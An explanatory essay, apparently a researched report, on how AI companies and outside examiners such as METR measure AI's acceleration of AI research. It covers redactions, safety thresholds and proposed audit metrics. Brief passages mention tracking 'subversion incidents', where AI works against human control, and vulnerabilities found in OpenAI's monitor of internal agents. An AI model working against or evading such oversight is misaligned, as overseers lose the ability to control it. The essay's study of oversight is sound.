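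Two failures out of two are weak evidence, since an agent that succeeds 75% of the time would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of failing twice in a row. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team's analysis of the logs, which took more than a hundred hours, is more informative than the two rejections because it shows where the agents went wrong.

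This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, which covers only well-defined tasks under human direction. The agents in the study had an open question and no supervisor. OpenAI's own researchers describe much the same weakness in the November report. According to Infobae, they complain that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", meaning low-quality output that people have to check closely before building on it. A good supervisor might have told the agents on the second day to go back to their better idea, but the published success rates for long tasks don't measure that kind of help well.

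### Reasons to look stronger or weaker

A company that sells AI agents benefits if investors and customers believe those agents do valuable research. Seeming furthest ahead may also help it attract ambitious recruits. Once its chief executive has named a month for reaching a goal, the company has a reason to define that goal generously.

Companies also have reasons to make AI's contribution look small. Their safety policies require stronger precautions past certain thresholds, some of which depend on how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic, for example, watches for a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It claimed that this would take about 40 times normal productivity, which put its own fourfold gain far below the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying in November that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed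 its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.)

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, and says some parts are becoming automated while people stay involved. This finding may well be correct, but it is the more convenient one for a company releasing a model.

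OpenAI's announcement shows how a company can satisfy both kinds of incentive at once. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same week it claimed to have an automated intern. The model's debugging score was too low to suggest "High" self-improvement ability. High corresponds to a mid-career research engineer, so a model can do an intern's work well and still be below the threshold. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the word "intern" for this purpose, and it had set the goal almost a year earlier.

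Competition is another reason companies withhold figures. OpenAI says it balances transparency against the need to protect security and proprietary information. A detailed breakdown of which research tasks agents do well, and with what tools, would help a rival decide where to invest. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company withheld a figure because it was useful to competitors or because it was embarrassing.

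OpenAI says it publishes its reports because it wants the public to know how the most capable systems are developing, hopes other companies will follow, and wants the field to agree on common measurements. It also thinks the law should require companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and adds that its reports don't mean it intends to pursue full self-improvement. These reasons fit what the company has released. A company interested only in publicity would be unlikely to announce that its agents succeed on just 25% of inference code, or to warn that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. OpenAI has also rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High, so it has not always stayed below its thresholds.

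Anthropic has also published unflattering qualifications, such as its warning about the eightfold increase in merged code. But honest people can still be biased. Staff who feel that their work has become much faster will tend to trust a measure that confirms this and look for faults in one that doesn't.

Publishing more also invites more criticism. Naam could calculate an unimpressive 16-minute horizon for OpenAI because OpenAI released success rates by task length. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible, but it also protects Anthropic from a similar calculation. If readers punish only the companies that release enough detail to criticise, other companies will learn to release less.

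### Why the figures don't rank the companies

Anthropic's latest rate for open-ended tasks is 76%, and OpenAI's rate for two-to-four-hour tasks is 46%. Almost every part of the measurement differs between the two, so these rates don't show that Claude is ahead.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 76% | 46% |
| Period | May 2026 | October 2026 |
| What makes a task hard | It has no clear specification | A person would need two to four hours |
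| Whose work | Claude Code sessions from undisclosed teams | The research organisation |
| Who judges | A Claude model | OpenAI's own classifier |

One agent could produce both numbers. Suppose it succeeds on 90% of tasks that take a person less than an hour and on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. If 70% of a company's open-ended tasks are of the short kind and the rest are of the long kind, its success rate on open-ended tasks is

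0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 46% = 77%

which is about what Anthropic reports. Anthropic hasn't published how long its open-ended tasks take, so nobody outside can tell whether its agents are better than OpenAI's, equally good or worse.

Two companies' results aren't necessarily comparable, even on the same scale. Naam's 80% horizons for OpenAI and Google both come from charts of success against task length, but Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. Google's researchers may also give their agents harder work. To rank the companies, someone would have to run their agents on the same tasks, with the same budget and the same judge.

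## What can outside examiners verify?

METR has come closest to checking an AI company's claims from the inside. In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow their improvement. METR answered all three questions, but readers have to take much of each answer on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

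### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic also gave them its internal surveys and figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount, code output and spending on agents.

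Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic declined to provide information in a few cases. According to passages that Zvi quotes from the assessment, two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time collecting and analysing data and giving feedback. METR could hardly have managed without them, but their involvement means that Anthropic's own staff helped shape what METR saw.

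METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. That risk probably influences METR more than the tokens do, because it cannot do this kind of work without a company's permission.

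### How METR got to "twice as fast"

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the score grew in two periods:

acceleration = growth rate since October 2025 / growth rate before October 2025

METR estimates an acceleration of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this estimate, Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did before. For example, the acceleration would be 1.9 if the index had gained 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year since.

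The result depends as much on the earlier rate as on the recent one. If the true rate before October 2025 had been 13 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would give an acceleration of only 1.5. METR lists this as a possible source of error because Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow.

METR also analysed the data in other ways and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The low end is well below the confidence interval, so the choice of method adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

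Including unreleased models also changes the measured acceleration. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae says METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and Model 4 between September and October. Zvi argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

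METR's overall conclusion is a judgement based on all of this evidence. METR believes that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the METR staff on the project held this view.

"Well-specified" tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, and METR warns that the speedup may not extend to messier work, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says* (2026). Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. But METR has seen signs that AECI sometimes understates how much a model's real-world impact has grown.

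### How much of the speedup comes from AI

In its summary, METR attributes "a majority" of the current acceleration to AI. In the assessment itself, it guesses that the share is perhaps 80%. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. But better training methods or more researchers could also speed up progress. METR had data on both, including which staff Anthropic credited with which advances, but the public version doesn't break down AI's contribution by stage of training, so readers can't see how METR got to 80%.

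Staff surveys are a poor guide to this share. In the October polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model claimed to be 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Redwood Research's formula, that gain would make progress about three times as fast. If AI accounted for 80% of METR's doubling, it would make progress 1.8 times as fast, which would require labour to be only about four times as productive. That is still far more than the 1.55 times Redwood guessed in the spring.

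People outside Anthropic have tried to estimate the labour gain from published figures. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, which is doubtful for code written by agents. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

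Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. It cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about several possible bottlenecks as it received more information and is not confident in its current view.

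### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that information had been removed and say whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the public version includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

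Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR adds that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. The redacted material would therefore not settle the matter on its own. Another expert who saw the same evidence might have concluded that AI caused half of the speedup, and readers cannot judge which interpretation is better.

Readers can still check whether METR's headline estimate follows from the ranges it published, and they can compare benchmark scores for the Claude models that Anthropic has released. If Anthropic releases Models 2 to 4, anyone will be able to test whether they are as strong as the internal scores suggested, although further training before release could change the results. None of these checks would test the 80% figure or the view on bottlenecks.

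Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the assessment, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, he defends the redactions by saying that the evidence is commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern is reasonable if METR is right, because details of how to double the pace of progress would be very valuable to a competitor.

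A second group of examiners could check the evidence without publishing it, by reading the full version and saying only whether they agreed with METR. This would be especially useful for evidence with several plausible interpretations. Zvi suggests that Congress ask for the full report and, if necessary, subpoena Anthropic.

### The twofold threshold

Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an early warning. The risk report it published in August acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. METR also read the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

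METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public wording may have been literally true, but an examiner had to read the private version as well to know how close the estimate was to two and how unsure Anthropic was.

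METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Zvi, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic can find no sustained doubling attributable to AI even if METR is right that its overall pace has doubled. Suppose progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the gain. The simplest way to divide the gain is to treat it as a sum. The extra progress equals 100% of the old rate, and AI supplies 80% of that:

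1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

But AI and other improvements may multiply each other's effects. A better training method, for instance, is worth more if agents can also run experiments faster. In that case AI's share applies to the exponent:

2^0.8 = 1.74

Everything else then contributes a factor of 2^0.2 = 1.15, and 1.74 × 1.15 = 2. The table shows both calculations for METR's other figures, always with AI's share at 80%.

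| Overall acceleration | Due to AI, if gains add | Due to AI, if gains multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 (benchmark estimate) | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2 (METR's judgement) | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

For AI alone to double the pace, the overall acceleration would have to reach 2.25 if gains add, or 2.38 if they multiply. Both figures are well within the range that would not surprise METR. If the threshold applies to the overall pace, METR's central estimate has reached it, which would fit Ajeya Cotra's view that Anthropic has crossed it. The estimate falls slightly short if the threshold applies only to the part due to AI.

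No current method can reliably distinguish a 1.8-fold increase from a doubling, so it makes little sense for a company's precautions to depend on the difference. It would be safer for Anthropic to act once a doubling is plausible. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic's own analysis will cover where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments.

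### What an earlier review caught

METR had also reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this partly on a survey of staff. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options.

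METR considered the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion. Since Claude Opus 4.6, the model in question, was released, METR's own evaluations had indicated that it could not do research in key areas, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. An examiner without access to internal records can use this kind of check, though it works better for showing that a model is too weak to do research than for measuring how much it speeds researchers up.

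Anthropic's case also relied on internal test suites and on monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public report. An outside review therefore doesn't always cover the company's choice of what to publish. For an earlier report on sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so examiners can at least compare the two.

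Redwood Research would rather have a third party survey and interview Anthropic's staff, managers and leaders. This would prevent a company from miscounting its own survey, and staff might answer an outsider more candidly.

### Metrics for regular reporting

METR's assessment covers one company over one period. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes that companies, governments and independent groups track a set of metrics over time. The metrics are meant to show how much AI research is done by AI, how this affects progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. The table shows the paper's main proposals.

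| Metric | What it would record | Who would collect it |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D evaluations | How well models do on research tests | Companies |
| Randomised trials | How people and AI compare on research work | Companies |
| Staff surveys | Productivity gains that staff report | Companies, with surveys designed by third parties |
| High-stakes decisions | Where staff use AI to make important choices | Companies, which would also report to governments |
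| Time allocation | How researchers spend their hours | Companies, with time-tracking software from third parties |
| Oversight retrospectives | Faults in AI's work, including those that reviewers missed | Companies |
| Subversion incidents | Cases in which AI worked against human control | Companies, which would also report to governments |
| Headcount | How many researchers a company has | Companies, or third parties using public sources |
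| Compute distribution | What a company uses its computing power for | Companies, governments and third parties |
| Capital share | The part of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labour | Companies, which would also report to governments |
| Permission lists | What AI systems may do | Companies |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. Capital share would rise if chips became more expensive, even if AI did no more research. Headcount could grow while agents took over most existing work, if the company was also starting new projects. The number of recorded subversion incidents depends on how well the company looks for them, so better monitoring could make a safer system look worse.

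The easiest metrics to collect are ones a company already has, such as headcount and spending on computers, but they tend to reveal the least about what AI did. Randomised trials and oversight retrospectives would be more informative, but Chan and colleagues expect them to be among the proposals that take the most effort. They consider time allocation a little easier to measure. It would show, for instance, whether researchers who now write less code spend that time on new ideas or on checking what agents wrote.

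Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with figures combined across the industry. Combined figures protect companies but can hide the one that matters most. If two companies had an acceleration of 1.1 and a third had 2.6, the average would be 1.6, which would not cause alarm. A government would need the individual figures even if it published only the average.

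METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the review midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. So Anthropic's statement that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D computing power in one week of July remains unchecked.

### Evaluators who stay

Anthropic has committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company on a continuing basis. The commitment is part of chief executive Dario Amodei's September proposal to "pace the frontier", which calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Anthropic also wants outside evaluators to monitor its R&D Automation Index.

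By 5 November, Anthropic had given few details of how this would work. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators and showed well why they are useful. In his statement, he didn't name any evaluators, give a start date or explain what they would be allowed to publish.

A permanent evaluator could see changes that METR's team could not, because METR's assessment period ended on 29 October. If Anthropic replaces its AI judge in December, for example, METR may not find out, whereas a permanent evaluator could ask for both judges to label the same sessions before the old one is removed. The evaluator could also see which measures the company stops tracking. But if Anthropic keeps the right to redact anything non-public, a longer stay will mainly inform the evaluators and add little that anyone else can check.

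Outsiders have also worked inside OpenAI, though on a different question. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors the company's internal agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified the fixes.

### What an audit would need

An auditor checking a success rate should sample from the complete set of sessions. Suppose 600 of a company's 1,000 sessions succeeded, but the folder it gives the auditor is missing 100 of the failures. The auditor could label every session in the folder correctly and still confirm a success rate of 67% (600 of 900) when the true rate is 60%. METR's public summary of the data it received lists sample tasks from Anthropic's benchmarks, with the answers and what agents spent on them, but does not list the logs of ordinary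 work sessions.

The auditor should then relabel the sample without seeing the original labels, the dates or the names of the models. Comparing the two sets of labels would show whether the original judge had become more lenient over time. Blinding can't be perfect, since an experienced reader may recognise a model by its style. No outside group appears to have published a blind relabelling of Anthropic's or OpenAI's work sessions.

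Definitions have to stay fixed as well. Before anyone calculates a result, the company and the auditor should write down what counts as a success, which period they will compare and how they will treat unclear sessions. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much such choices can matter. METR published the whole range, which is nearly as good as fixing the definitions in advance because nobody can then present the most convenient analysis as the only one. OpenAI changed its method between its two reports, so it would have to recalculate the old months under the new rules to keep its series consistent.

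Finally, the company should give the auditor a list of everything it plans to measure, and the auditor should later report what happened to each item. METR has done part of this by disclosing the dropped compute check and listing the evidence it had to leave out. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a comparable list of the measures it tracks internally but doesn't release.

Relabelling would not take very much work. At half an hour per session, one person could relabel 500 sessions in about six weeks. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on its assessment of Anthropic.
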